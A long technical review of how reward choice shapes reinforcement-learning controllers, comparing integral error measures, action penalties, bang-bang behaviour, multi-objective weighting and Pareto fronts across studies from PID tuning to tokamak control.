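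They rank the rewards, from most to least robust, as Lyapunov, exponential, progressive and linear. The progressive reward gave fast convergence and low tracking error but poorer recovery from attacks, particularly with DDPG. The linear reward had the largest steady-state error. DDPG's results also varied more across rewards than PPO's, so a study using only one of these algorithms could have reached a different conclusion about how much the reward matters.

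A penalty on accumulated error plausibly explains the Lyapunov result. Under discounting, rewarding decreases in a quantity amounts to penalizing the quantity itself, as with the tokamak reward. The progressive reward therefore amounts to a discounted ISE penalty, and the Lyapunov reward adds the penalty on accumulated error. In a PID loop, the policy can keep accumulated error small by raising the integral gain, which also removes offsets faster.

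The poor result for the linear reward is more puzzling. Near the target, exp(α·|e|) − 1 is almost equal to α·|e|, so with the same α the two rewards should penalize small errors almost equally. Garcés and colleagues list no values for α or κ. They kept the same penalties on control effort in every case, but this does not make the comparison even, because if one performance term is ten times larger than another, the same effort penalty matters a tenth as much.

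A controller that recovers completely scores 0 on "adaptive capacity", one of their resilience scores. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error after an attack to the mean squared error before it, limited to between 0 and 1, so equal errors before and after give 0. To score 0.9, a controller's error after the attack has to be a tenth of what it was before, which is easiest if the controller tracked badly to begin with. The results appear as radar charts without a table of values, and the discussion includes a "balanced" reward that the method section never defines. The ranking is a reasonable lead for further tests, but it is weak evidence on its own.

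### Return and ISE disagree on a real heater

Most of these experiments ran only in simulation. Abbasi Brujeni's (2010) University of Alberta thesis, *Dynamic Tuning of PI-Controllers based on Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Methods*, used a real steam-heated water tank and recorded both the learner's return and ISE, so readers can see the two measures diverge on physical equipment.

At every step, the learner picked one of six pairs of PI gains. The pairs came from internal model control (IMC), a standard method that computes gains from a plant model and a chosen speed of response. The cost at each step was the squared error, and the discount factor was 0.95. The learner trained in simulation first, then continued training on the tank. The return here is a discounted cost, so lower is better in both columns.

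| Controller on the real tank | Return | ISE |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest IMC gains | 552 | 6,380 |
| Slowest IMC gains | 893 | 8,838 |
| Learned in simulation | 743 | 6,046 |
| After 2 more hours on the tank | 593 | 5,915 |
| After 3 hours | 535 | 5,852 |
| After 5 hours | 515 | 5,450 |

On arrival, the learned controller beat the fastest IMC gains on ISE by 5% but lost to them on return by 35%. An engineer who looked only at ISE would have called the training a success, although the controller was performing poorly on return, the quantity it was trained to optimise. After another five hours, it beat them on both measures, having improved return by 31% and ISE by 10%.

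Discounting probably accounts for much of the disagreement. The test ran for 300 steps and included both upward and downward target changes. If the return counts from the start of the test, as its formula implies, an error 100 steps in has only 0.6% of the weight of an error at the start. The return then depends almost entirely on the first target change, while ISE depends on all of them. Abbasi Brujeni observed less overshoot and oscillation for upward changes after training, but no clear improvement for downward ones. She attributed the lack of improvement to limits on the steam valve and to the different dynamics of cooling.

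### When a conventional tuner does better

In *Reinforcement learning–driven proportional–integral–derivative controller tuning for mass–spring systems*, Demircioğlu and Bakır (2025) used TD3, a refinement of DDPG, to tune a PID controller for a simulated mass on a damped spring. They, too, compared the result with MATLAB's conventional tuner, which achieved slightly better overshoot and settling time. They concluded that learning did not surpass the classical approach on this linear system.

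Their main subject was the training settings. With too small a memory of past experience, the controller became unstable. Tracking became reliable once the memory held at least 100,000 steps and each update drew on 64 to 128 of them. Changes unrelated to the reward can thus turn a good controller into a bad one, so a comparison of rewards under one arbitrary set of training settings may reflect how well those settings suit each reward.

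A learning method can also perform worse than a conventional tuner because the two optimize different objectives. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, avoids this problem in a worked example of PI tuning by giving both methods the same quadratic objective. It says model-based tuning is faster for fairly simple tasks with few parameters, and recommends learning for strongly nonlinear plants or gains that must adapt.

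### The missing test of IAE, ISE, ITAE and ITSE

Searches found no study that trains the same learner on the same plant with each of the four classical integral measures in turn. The closest studies each cover part of this comparison.

*PC-Gym* (2024), a collection of simulated chemical processes for testing learning algorithms, offers absolute-error, squared-error and sparse rewards for target tracking. The sparse reward is given only when the squared error is below a threshold. These options are included to show that users can define their own rewards, but the collection would be a convenient place to run the missing test.

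*TASAC* (2022) trains controllers for a batch reactor on absolute error multiplied by time, then scores them by the integral of that quantity (ITAE), averaged over ten random seeds. It compares algorithms under this one reward, so it doesn't show the effect of changing the reward. Because the 
score uses the same measure as training, it also doesn't show whether other aspects of performance got better or worse.

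Outside reinforcement learning, *A Novel Fractional Order Fuzzy PID Controller* (2012) tunes a PID variant by numerically optimising ITAE, ITSE and two indices with heavier time weights, each combined with a term for the control signal. It reports that time weighting shortens settling, and that ITSE produces a larger control signal than ITAE after a sudden target change. This agrees with the calculations for the second-order system, where ITSE gives the faster rise. But the finding may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because an optimiser that searches gains directly has no discounting or policy network.

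Some designers have given up on a direct link between criterion and reward. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) calls it "particularly challenging" to map settling time, overshoot and steady-state error onto parts of a reward. It uses bell-shaped rewards on an error x, in the form

α·exp(−a·x²) + β·exp(−b·x²)

A single bell-shaped reward has its steepest slope at x = 1/√(2a), so it guides the learner best at one distance from the target. That distance is 0.71 with a = 1 and 0.07 with a = 100. Adding a wide bell to a narrow one guides the learner both far from the target and near it. The designer can then adjust early response and final accuracy through the weights α and β, but must find their values by trial. Too heavy a penalty on changes in the action, for example, left large steady-state errors.

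### Why the results disagree

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two rewards. In the second-order system, perfect training on ISE gives a damping ratio of 0.5, with an ISE of 1 and an ITAE of 2.94. Perfect training on ITAE gives a damping ratio of 0.752, with an ISE of 1.08 and an ITAE of 1.95. The ITAE reward is therefore 8% worse than the ISE reward when scored by ISE and a third better when scored by ITAE. Both results are correct, but each depends on the score as much as on the reward.

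Trial length matters most for measures that weight error by time. Kumar and Detroja's rise-time controller leaves a small error that decays with a time constant of about 17 seconds. Over an unlimited trial, its recalculated ITAE is 34.5, against 16.4 for MATLAB's gains. If the trial ended after 20 seconds, the values would be 15.8 and 14.2, and the worst controller in the table would look nearly as good as the best. Lawrence and colleagues require a test to run until steady state, but a small error that decays this slowly is easy to miss.

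The effect of the reward also depends on the plant. A turbine whose speed accumulates the effect of the valve needs hardly any integral action. On this turbine, the overshoot reward led to a proportional gain of 0.84, about a tenth of the gains from the other two rewards. On the second-order plant, it led to about a third of the gain from the rise-time reward. On a plant that accumulates its input, several integral measures have no optimum, so the learner's limits determine the result.

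Randomness in training can also produce differences in overshoot. The controllers with damping ratios of 0.4 and 0.625, which tied on ISE, both came within 2.5% of the minimum but overshot by 25% and 8%. A learner this close to the optimum has done well by most standards, but two such runs on the *same* reward could differ more in overshoot than the theoretical optima for ISE and ITSE do. With one run per reward, as in Kumar and Detroja's tables, a difference in overshoot may come from the random seed.

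Discounting, units and training time also affect these comparisons, as the heater and PI experiments illustrate. The final factor is the test task. Abbasi Brujeni's learner had trained on target changes, and when hot water flowed into the tank as a disturbance, it oscillated steadily after the third change of flow. The fastest IMC gains brought the temperature back to target. In a separate run with such a disturbance, about an hour and a half of training eliminated the oscillation.

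### An experiment that would separate the causes

A clean test could start with a PI controller on a simulated second-order plant, because two gains are few enough to search exhaustively. Before any learning, a search over a fine grid of gains, within fixed limits on gain and voltage, would find the best controller for each of IAE, ISE, ITAE and ITSE. Any differences between these four controllers would be due only to the choice of measure.

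The learner would then train on each measure, receiving one undiscounted reward at the end of each trial. Trials would be long enough for every reasonable response to settle. The gap between a trained controller and the computed optimum for its measure shows how far learning fell short. If the optimum for ISE overshoots by 16% and the trained controller by 25%, the extra nine percentage points come from imperfect learning rather than from the measure.

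The experimenters would then change one thing at a time, by setting the discount factor below 1, shortening the trial, changing the reward's scale tenfold, or halving the training. They could also compute a new optimum for the discounted and shortened versions. If the trained controller follows the new optimum, the changed objective is responsible. If the controller changes while the optimum stays the same, the cause is the learning algorithm. Tests on a plant with a delay and on one that accumulates its input would show which conclusions still hold when the plant changes.

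The number of runs needed to compare two rewards depends on how much results vary between seeds. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference d between two averages takes about 16·(s/d)² runs per group, where s is the standard deviation. In the simple second-order system, the optima for IAE and ITSE differ in overshoot by 3.6 percentage points. If overshoot had a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, detecting that difference would take about 31 runs for each reward.

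Every controller should get a score on all the criteria, including control effort, with bands and units fixed in advance. A second round could replace the PI controller with a neural network that sets the voltage directly. The network would need elapsed time as an input when trained on either of the two time-weighted rewards. Exhaustive search would no longer be possible, but the PI controllers from the first round would provide a baseline that the network should at least match.

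## Criteria left out of the reward

The optima for the integral error measures assumed a fixed natural frequency, but a learner that tunes a real loop can usually change the frequency as well. For a unit step and any natural frequency ω,

ISE = (ζ + 1/(4ζ)) / ω

The best damping ratio ζ is still 0.5, but doubling the natural frequency ω halves the ISE at every damping ratio, so a faster response always scores better. Overshoot depends only on ζ, so it doesn't limit ω. The actuator limits the speed, but a reward based only on error doesn't account for this.

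### The voltage behind a faster response

A linear model of the water tanks puts numbers on this. Let each tank have a time constant T of 30 seconds, and let each extra volt raise the final level by 4 cm, so that

T²·y″ + 2T·y′ + y = 4·Δu

where Δu is the voltage above the 2.5 V that holds the starting level of 10 cm. Just after a target step of 10 cm, y and y′ are still zero, but the second-order response requires y″ = 10ω². The voltage therefore has to jump by 2.5·(Tω)². With ζ = 0.5 this gives:

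| Natural frequency ω (rad/s) | ISE (cm²·s) | Overshoot | Voltage just after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 16% | 8.1 V |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 16% | 25 V |
| 0.2 | 500 | 16% | 92.5 V |

The pump can deliver only 10 V, so the second and third rows are impossible, and the highest feasible ω is about 0.057. A gain tuner trained on ISE would keep raising its gains until it reached the pump's limit or the edge of the permitted range. Kumar and Detroja's reward for rise time probably pushed the proportional gain up in the same way. A penalty on voltage would give ω a finite best value, though someone would then have to choose its weight.

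A policy that sets the voltage directly can also switch the pump between 10 V and zero as needed. Engineers call this bang-bang control.

### Why the best action is often an extreme

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses optimal control theory to explain why learned policies so often choose extreme actions. The argument covers systems in which the action a, limited to between −1 and 1, has a proportional effect on how the state changes. If κ is the future reward that a small positive push would add, per unit of action, then the best action at each moment maximises κ·a minus any penalty the reward includes for the action itself.

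| Charge for the action | Quantity to maximise | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| None | κ·a | 1 or −1, depending on the sign of κ |
| Absolute value | κ·a − \|a\| | 0 if κ is between −1 and 1, otherwise an extreme |
| Square | κ·a − a² | κ/2, or the nearest limit |

Without a penalty on the action, even a tiny advantage justifies full power. The argument leaves the action undetermined only when κ is exactly zero. With an absolute-value penalty, the controller may also switch off, and with a squared penalty it generally chooses intermediate actions.

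Minimizing the integral of squared error (ISE) alone can make a motor reverse infinitely often, as happens when it can push a mass either way with limited force. In units where the mass, the force limit and the distance to the target are all 1, the fastest controller applies full force forwards for one unit of time and full force backwards for another. The mass then stops exactly on target, and the ISE is 0.767. The controller with the lowest possible ISE brakes slightly later, after 53% of the distance instead of 50%. It overshoots by 5.9%, comes back at full force, misses by 0.3% on the other side, and keeps reversing. After the first braking phase, each burst lasts about a quarter as long as the one before, so all the reversals happen in a finite time.

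All this switching lowers the ISE by about 0.3%, to 0.764. Any designer who cared about the motor would prefer the fastest controller, which reverses only once. A digital controller can switch only once per time step, so it can't reproduce the infinite sequence, but the incentive to brake late and correct hard is the same.

Seyde and colleagues also tested the idea on eight simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection that includes walking robots and a pole on a cart. In four learning algorithms, they replaced the usual policy, which can choose any action in the range, with one that could choose only the two extremes. The restricted policies generally performed about as well. On several tasks, ordinary policies also chose the extremes most of the time after training.

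The exceptions fit the theory, since they occurred on tasks whose reward penalizes actions. On the cart task with such a penalty, the ordinary policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and then near-zero actions to balance it. A restricted policy could also balance the pole, but it kept incurring the penalty because it could not push gently. In another test, restricted policies that learned by imitating ordinary ones did well on every task except the humanoid.

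These results don't show that bang-bang control is good for machines, because most of the benchmark rewards leave out energy and maintenance costs. Seyde and colleagues stress that these costs matter on real robots. They also found that action penalties can make learning harder by reducing exploration.

### An industrial simulation with two faulty rewards

*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a reward leaves out either error or effort. The paper uses the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant with three inputs called velocity, gain and shift. The controller has to move the output to a target, for example from 50 to 70, while keeping energy consumption and mechanical fatigue low.

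The reward supplied with the simulation is

−(consumption + fatigue)

Gu and colleagues say that it encourages inaction. The formula supports them, since it gives no credit for reaching the target, and any extra consumption on the way there lowers the score. They also reject the obvious alternative, the negative squared error, because without a charge for effort it encourages switching between extremes. Their own reward combines all three quantities:

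−(1.0·((target − output)/10)² + 0.005·consumption + 0.005·fatigue)

Gu and colleagues did not train any learner on the two faulty rewards, so they have no before-and-after measurement of the correction. The two returns they highlight, −291.56 and −203.46, both use the corrected reward. The first comes from a PI controller that sets the velocity input while gain and shift stay at neutral values. The second comes from a retuned PI controller with gain at −1 and shift at +1, settings one of the learners discovered. Over 200 steps, the difference amounts to about 88 units of consumption and fatigue per step, if both controllers track equally well.

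The TD3 learner found those settings, and its best run scored −204.92, almost the same as the second PI controller. The settings are at the extremes of the permitted range, but the policy held them constant instead of switching, so extreme actions are not always a fault.

DDPG, trained on the same corrected reward, still switched between extremes in the run shown and never settled. Gu and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to overestimate the value of extreme actions. TD3 settled smoothly in its successful runs, so the reward did not make switching inevitable, and the algorithm is the more likely cause. Over 50 training runs, both algorithms were unreliable, either solving the task or getting stuck at a poor policy, and one failed TD3 run drove the output to 100.

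The corrected reward may also leave a small incentive to miss the target. Gu and colleagues give 400 as a typical consumption, which subtracts 2 points from the reward at each step. Cutting consumption by 1% recovers 0.02 points, as much as the penalty for an error of 1.4 units. Consumption and fatigue are meant only to break ties, but close to the target they can outweigh the error.

### A reward on accumulated error

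Another way to study omitted criteria is to train on one reward and then measure many other things. In a 2024 conference paper, *Model Free Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Controller for Setpoint Tracking*, Tavakkoli, Sarhadi and Clement did this with twelve criteria. Their simulated plant has the transfer function

(0.5s − 1) / (s² + 3s + 2)

and its output first moves the wrong way after a change of target. The baseline was a linear quadratic integral (LQI) controller, which is an LQR with the accumulated error added to its inputs. One DDPG learner tuned the gains of a linear controller with the same structure, and another trained a neural network that set the command directly. The reward was

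−(10·(accumulated error)² + command²)

The results include two measures of robustness. Gain margin is how much stronger the plant's response can become before the loop goes unstable, and delay margin is how much extra delay the loop can tolerate.

| Criterion | LQI | DDPG, linear gains | DDPG, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 21.5% | 45.1% | 15.3% |
| Movement the wrong way | 7.7% | 7.7% | 22.5% |
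| Settling time | 6.7 s | 9.4 s | 3.7 s |
| Total change in the command | 40.4 | 82.7 | 26.9 |
| Peak command | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Gain margin | 27.8 dB | 2.3 dB | 18.1 dB |
| Delay margin | 0.85 s | 0.08 s | 0.55 s |

The neural network settled fastest and changed its command least, but it used the highest command its output layer allowed and moved furthest in the wrong direction. On a plant like this, a faster response generally starts with a larger movement the wrong way, and the reward has no term to discourage that movement.

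The reward as printed also favours overshoot. Accumulated error is the control area up to the current time, so overshoot and a higher integral gain both reduce it. LQI does not favour a high integral gain in this way, because it computes the gains for a return to zero, where the integral term does not have to supply a constant command. This difference could explain the learned gains' high overshoot and tiny delay margin.

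Tavakkoli and colleagues report a 21.5% overshoot for their LQI controller, but recalculating the controller from the plant model and weights they printed gives only about 1%. They may have used different weights from those printed, so it isn't clear how much of any overshoot in the table comes from the reward.

### Four algorithms with one reward

The 2025 preprint of *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* and its 2026 journal version extend this approach to four algorithms: DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2, which plans ahead with a learned model of the plant. The baseline is again LQI. The reward penalizes the squares of each plant state and of the accumulated error with a weight of 10, and the square of the command with a weight of 1. These weights are the same for every plant. The reward has no term for overshoot, settling time, changes in the command or stability margins.

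Three of the plants exist only in simulation: a chemical reactor that initially responds in the wrong direction, a pair of masses joined by a spring, and an underwater vehicle that has to hold a heading. The table gives results under ideal conditions.

| Plant and criterion | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor: overshoot | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 12.6% | 34.5% |
| Reactor: settling time | 7.7 s | 6.1 s | 3.3 s | 5.5 s | 8.1 s |
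| Reactor: total change in command | 1.65 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 3.50 |
| Reactor: gain margin | 40 dB | 2.1 dB | 2.5 dB | 1.9 dB | 1.8 dB |
| Masses: overshoot | 11.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Masses: settling time | 5.7 s | 10.7 s | 7.9 s | 7.7 s | 8.3 s |
| Masses: total change in command | 45.9 | 21.3 | 10.9 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Masses: gain margin | 21.2 dB | 1.4 dB | 2.9 dB | 2.0 dB | 2.5 dB |
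| Vehicle: overshoot | 5.5% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Vehicle: settling time | 6.6 s | 4.5 s | 2.8 s | 3.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Vehicle: total change in command | 10.0 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 11.1 | 20.3 |
| Vehicle: gain margin | 25.3 dB | 16.2 dB | 15.9 dB | 16.5 dB | 13.3 dB |

On the reactor, overshoot ranges from none to 34.5% under the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain the spread. Some algorithms may have come closer to the optimum than others, or very different responses may produce almost the same return, as damping ratios on either side of 0.5 do under ISE. The individual controllers' returns would help distinguish these explanations, but the results tables don't include them.

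All four learned controllers have a smaller gain margin than LQI on all three plants. With DDPG on the two masses, the loop would become unstable if the plant responded 18% more strongly. LQI gets its wide margins from the same quadratic cost, because linear feedback that is optimal for such a cost comes with stability guarantees. A neural network has no such guarantees, and training on a single exact model doesn't reward it for coping with a different one. The low margins therefore come from the combination of an omitted criterion and a more flexible controller. On the two masses, however, all four learned controllers have a larger delay margin than LQI.

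The underwater vehicle gives the clearest sign of a command that is cheap under the reward but hard on the actuator. TD3's total absolute command is 3.9, against 11.0 for LQI, but its command changes more than six times as much over the test. The reward charges for the size of the command and not for changes in it. On the two masses, however, LQI has both the largest commands and the most change, so the omission doesn't always have this effect. (The text praises LQI's smoothness on that plant, although its own figure is the worst of the five.)

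Each column of the table shows the training run with the highest return out of five. According to the journal version, which also gives averages over five runs for the vehicle, the low spread makes the selected runs representative. This can't be right for PPO, whose average overshoot is 7.9% with a standard deviation of 0.42 points, while the selected run has 9.9%. No value in a group of five can lie more than two standard deviations from the group's mean, so the two figures must come from different runs or different tests.

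A harsher test reversed the ranking on robustness. The vehicle had to make a larger heading change, with limits on the rudder's angle and speed and with extra dynamics that were absent from training. LQI became unstable because its accumulated error kept growing while the rudder was at its limit. The learned controllers stayed stable, though they overshot by 20% to 58%. LQI had no standard protection against this build-up, and according to the journal version, the test does not show that the learned controllers have an advantage over methods designed for robustness.

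Both versions conclude that learning did not do much better than simple linear feedback on ordinary tasks. The preprint adds that small gains in accumulated reward may bring no practical benefit.

### Abrupt commands on real quadrotors

Rapid changes in the command matter more on hardware, where they heat motors and drain batteries. In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) set out to fix this problem in Neuroflight, an earlier system from their group that learned to control a racing quadrotor's rotation.

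Neuroflight included smoothness in its reward. At each step, the reward subtracted 100 times the largest change in any motor command, with commands scaled from 0 to 1. The controllers flew smoothly in simulation. On the real quadrotor, the motor commands oscillated at high frequency, and only one of dozens of trained controllers was flyable. By the tests for separating causes, this points first to the simulator, because the same reward led to smooth control in simulation.

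The relative sizes of the reward's terms may have contributed. The reward also included a bonus of up to 1,000 points per step for keeping the error within a set threshold with little motor power. At 30% average power the bonus was 700 points, while the smoothness penalty for changing a motor command by a tenth of its range was only 10. If vibration or sensor noise made it harder to keep the error within the threshold on the real machine, that penalty was too small to discourage constant correction.

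Mysore and colleagues replaced the reward and changed the observations and the training targets. The peak frequency of the motor oscillations fell from about 330 Hz to 130 Hz, and their amplitude became much smaller. The average tracking error was 4.2 degrees per second. They report lower power use and better tracking than a tuned PID controller. Because they changed several things together, these results can't be attributed to the new reward alone.

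More recent hardware tests show that learned controllers can produce smoother commands than classical ones, even without a specific penalty on command changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* includes tests of altitude control on the Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadrotor, using policies trained in simulation.

| Total change in command | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
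| Simulation | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Real quadrotor | 18.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

According to the accompanying text, this measure rose by a factor of two to three for all algorithms, but in the table only LQI's rose that much, and two of the learned controllers became slightly smoother. This is partly because they responded more slowly. Their rise times on the real quadrotor were 0.60 to 0.80 seconds, compared with 0.30 for LQI. Their overshoot was also slightly lower, at 22% to 29% compared with 30%.

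Low power use does not require smooth commands. *Learning to Exploit Passive Dynamics for Energy-Efficient Target Hopping* (2026) compares a PPO policy with a tuned PID system on a quadcopter that bounces on a spring leg. Over repeated 1.2-metre hops, the policy used 11.27 W on average and the PID system 16.26 W, a saving of 31%. The policy fired the rotors in brief pulses at take-off and relied more on the spring, while the PID system kept thrust higher on the way up and down. These averages come from one run of each controller, with six hops for the policy and five for the PID system, so they give little indication of how much the saving would vary between training runs.

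## Weighting several criteria in one reward

The usual remedy for a reward that leaves out a criterion is to add a term for it, as Gu and colleagues did when they combined squared error, consumption and fatigue. Each term needs a weight, and the weights determine how much of one criterion the learner will give up to improve another.

### The price that a weight sets

A weighted sum of n costs has the form

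J = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

and the reward is −J. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the best controller unchanged, so only the ratios matter. The ratio w₂/w₁ is an exchange rate: it gives the increase in C₁ that the learner will accept to reduce C₂ by one unit.

For the second-order step response with natural frequency 1, suppose the designer adds the overshoot M, as a fraction of the step, to the integral of squared error:

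J = ISE + λ·M

With λ = 1.15, one percentage point of overshoot costs as much as 0.0115 of ISE. Starting from ζ = 0.5, extra damping at first removes a lot of overshoot and hardly raises ISE. The learner should keep adding damping until removing the next percentage point would raise ISE by more than 0.0115. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives the weight that leads to each damping ratio:

λ = (1 − 1/(4ζ²))·(1 − ζ²)^(3/2) / (πM)

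| Weight λ | Best damping ratio ζ | Overshoot | ISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 16.3% | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.596 | 9.7% | 1.015 |
| 1.15 | 0.690 | 5.0% | 1.052 |
| 2 | 0.763 | 2.5% | 1.091 |
| 5 | 0.852 | 0.6% | 1.146 |

A designer who wants 5% overshoot could therefore choose λ = 1.15, but only for this plant. On a plant half as fast, every ISE doubles, while the overshoot at each damping ratio stays the same. Reducing overshoot by a given amount now adds twice as much ISE. With the same λ, the learner ends up with 9% overshoot, because the weight sets only the trade-off between overshoot and ISE and does not limit overshoot. On a plant twice as fast, it ends up with 2%.

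Step size also matters if the designer leaves ISE in its original units, because ISE grows with the square of the step but percentage overshoot doesn't. In the water tank with ω = 0.05, a weight of 2,300 cm²·s gives 5% overshoot on a 10 cm step. With the same weight, a learner that tuned its gains separately for each step size would produce 12% overshoot on a 20 cm step and only 0.7% on a 5 cm step.

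Dividing ISE by the square of the step removes this effect. A more general method rescales every cost to run from 0 at its best value to 1 at its worst:

Ĉ = (C − Cmin) / (Cmax − Cmin)

Rescaling the criteria by their minimum and maximum values removes the units, but the trade-off between them then depends on which controllers set those values. If the damping ratio ζ can range from 0.5 to 1, equal weights on the rescaled ISE and overshoot lead to 3.5% overshoot. If the upper limit is 0.9, the same weights lead to 5.2%.

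### Compromises that no weighted sum can find

A controller is on the Pareto front if no other available controller improves one criterion without making another worse. For ISE and overshoot, the front consists of controllers with damping ratios from 0.5 to 1. Controllers with ratios below 0.5 are not on it because more damping would improve both criteria.

On a graph with ISE on the horizontal axis and overshoot on the vertical axis, this front is a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. Controllers with equal J lie on a straight line of slope −1/λ. Minimising J moves that line towards the origin until it just touches the curve. The front is convex, meaning that the curve bends this way throughout, so every point on it minimises J for some λ.

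Other fronts have parts that no weights can reach. Suppose a designer has three controllers, with two costs rescaled from 0 to 1:

| Controller | First cost | Second cost | Weighted sum | Larger cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | w | 1 |

All three are on the Pareto front. The first cost has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w. At least one of these weights is always 0.5 or less, so A or C always has a lower weighted sum than B. A designer who wants the balanced compromise, B, therefore cannot get it by adjusting w. The result is always A or C, and it switches between them at w = 0.5.

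The second-order response has a gap of this kind if the designer combines ISE with the 2% settling time, which jumps at certain damping ratios. For weights on settling time from about 0.001 to 0.045, the best damping ratio is 0.529. For every higher weight it is 0.78. A damping ratio of 0.77 is also on the front, but it isn't the best choice for any weight. Missing it loses little, since 0.78 settles much sooner at almost the same ISE. The jump from 0.529 to 0.78 would still confuse someone tuning by hand, because raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.04 has no effect, while raising it from 0.04 to 0.05 cuts the settling time from 5.8 to 3.6.

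Minimising the larger of the two costs instead of their sum selects B. So does minimising the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.85 for B and 1 for the others.

### Choosing weights for an ore mill

Van Niekerk, le Roux and Craig (2026), in *Artificial intelligence based learning methods for the automatic tuning*, use the Pareto front to choose weights. Their plant is a simulated ore mill with three PI controllers, which regulate the fineness of the ground ore, the volume of slurry in a tank and how full the mill is. The cost function adds the squared errors of these three quantities to the squared changes in the three inputs.

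They first rescale the costs and compute the front on a linear model of the mill with NSGA-II, an evolutionary search algorithm. The designer then picks a point on the front. If the front has slope m at that point, the weights are

w₁ = |m|/(1 + |m|) and w₂ = 1/(1 + |m|)

For the curve of ISE against overshoot, the slope at 5% overshoot is −0.87. The formula gives weights of 0.47 and 0.53, whose ratio is the earlier λ of 1.15. But the method can't make controller B the best choice. The slope between its neighbours A and C is −1, which gives equal weights, and A and C both beat B under those weights.

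Van Niekerk and colleagues balanced error against input changes by choosing the knee of the front, where it bends most sharply. The resulting controllers oscillated too much on the more realistic nonlinear model. The researchers attributed this to dynamics that the linear model left out, and changed the weights to 0.2 for error and 0.8 for input changes. They therefore chose the final weights by looking at the responses, as in ordinary hand tuning.

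They compared three tuners. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of the cost and uses it to choose the next trial. The third tuner, PPO, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kumar and Detroja used. Lower costs are better. The last column uses different weights, so its costs can't be compared with those in the other columns.

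| Tuner | Best cost in a long search | Trials to reach it | Cost after 40 trials | Cost after 40 trials, weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.2869 | 887 | 0.2897 | 0.1188 |
| Particle swarm | 0.2862 | 440 | 0.3085 | 0.1198 |
| PPO | 0.2870 | 2,340 | 0.9838 | 0.4095 |

Each trial takes two hours of plant time, so 40 trials take more than three days. PPO was far from finished after 40 trials, and van Niekerk and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation. With enough trials, the three tuners reached almost the same cost. This supports the paper's argument that the cost function, not the search method, limits how good the controller can be.

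Controllers with nearly equal costs can behave differently, even when the cost includes a term for input changes. In the last column, the costs for Bayesian optimisation and particle swarm differ by less than 1%. Yet van Niekerk and colleagues report that the new weights substantially reduced the first controller's oscillations and barely improved the second controller.

### Learning a set of policies

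Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones the choice of weights until after training. The learner receives a separate reward for each criterion at every step, so a policy's return is a list of numbers. One approach trains a policy for each of many weight settings and discards any policy that another beats on every criterion. A second approach gives one neural network the weights as an additional input, so the trained network can act on whichever weights the user enters. Either way, the designer chooses from a set of policies.

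For the tank, the designer could then compare a policy that overshoots by 10% and rises quickly with one that overshoots by 2% and rises slowly. Most people would find this easier than deciding in advance how much a percentage point of overshoot matters. The choice gets harder with more criteria. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings for two criteria, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. A thousand step responses are too many to inspect, so the designer has to narrow the set by some other rule.

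The quality of the set also depends on the training. A policy may look like a poor compromise because its training stopped too early. A criterion missing from the list is as unprotected as it would be with a single reward. Methods that train on weighted sums also miss compromises like controller B.

Randomisation fills that gap only on average. Choosing A or C by a coin toss before each trial gives an average of 0.5 on both costs, which beats B's 0.6, but every trial still has the worst possible result on one criterion. If the second cost measures how close the water comes to the rim, the operator gets a near-overflow in about half the trials. The designer therefore has to decide whether a criterion applies to the average or to each response.

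Kumar and Detroja also call their method multi-objective reinforcement learning, but it switches between three separately trained sets of gains within one response and doesn't offer the designer a range of compromises.

### Rewards that emphasise the worst criterion

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) combined rewards in a way that can favour balanced compromises. Their policy controlled the current, position and shape of the plasma together in TCV, a Swiss tokamak, by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic circuits 10,000 times a second. They built on a 2022 study by Degrave and colleagues, which first showed that a learned policy could do this on the real machine.

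They convert each error into a reward x between 0 and 1, and then combine these rewards with a function they call SmoothMax:

R = Σ wᵢxᵢ·exp(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ·exp(αxᵢ)

With α = 0, this is an ordinary weighted average. As α becomes more negative, the lowest rewards count for more, and below about −5 the result is close to the lowest reward.

If each reward is 1 minus the corresponding cost, controllers A, B and C have reward pairs of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). With equal weights and α = 0, their combined rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so B ranks last. With α = −5, they are 0.007, 0.4 and 0.007, so B ranks first. B ranks first whenever α is below about −0.4.

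Tracey and colleagues point out that strongly emphasizing the worst criterion can make learning harder, because progress on the other criteria then adds almost nothing to the reward.

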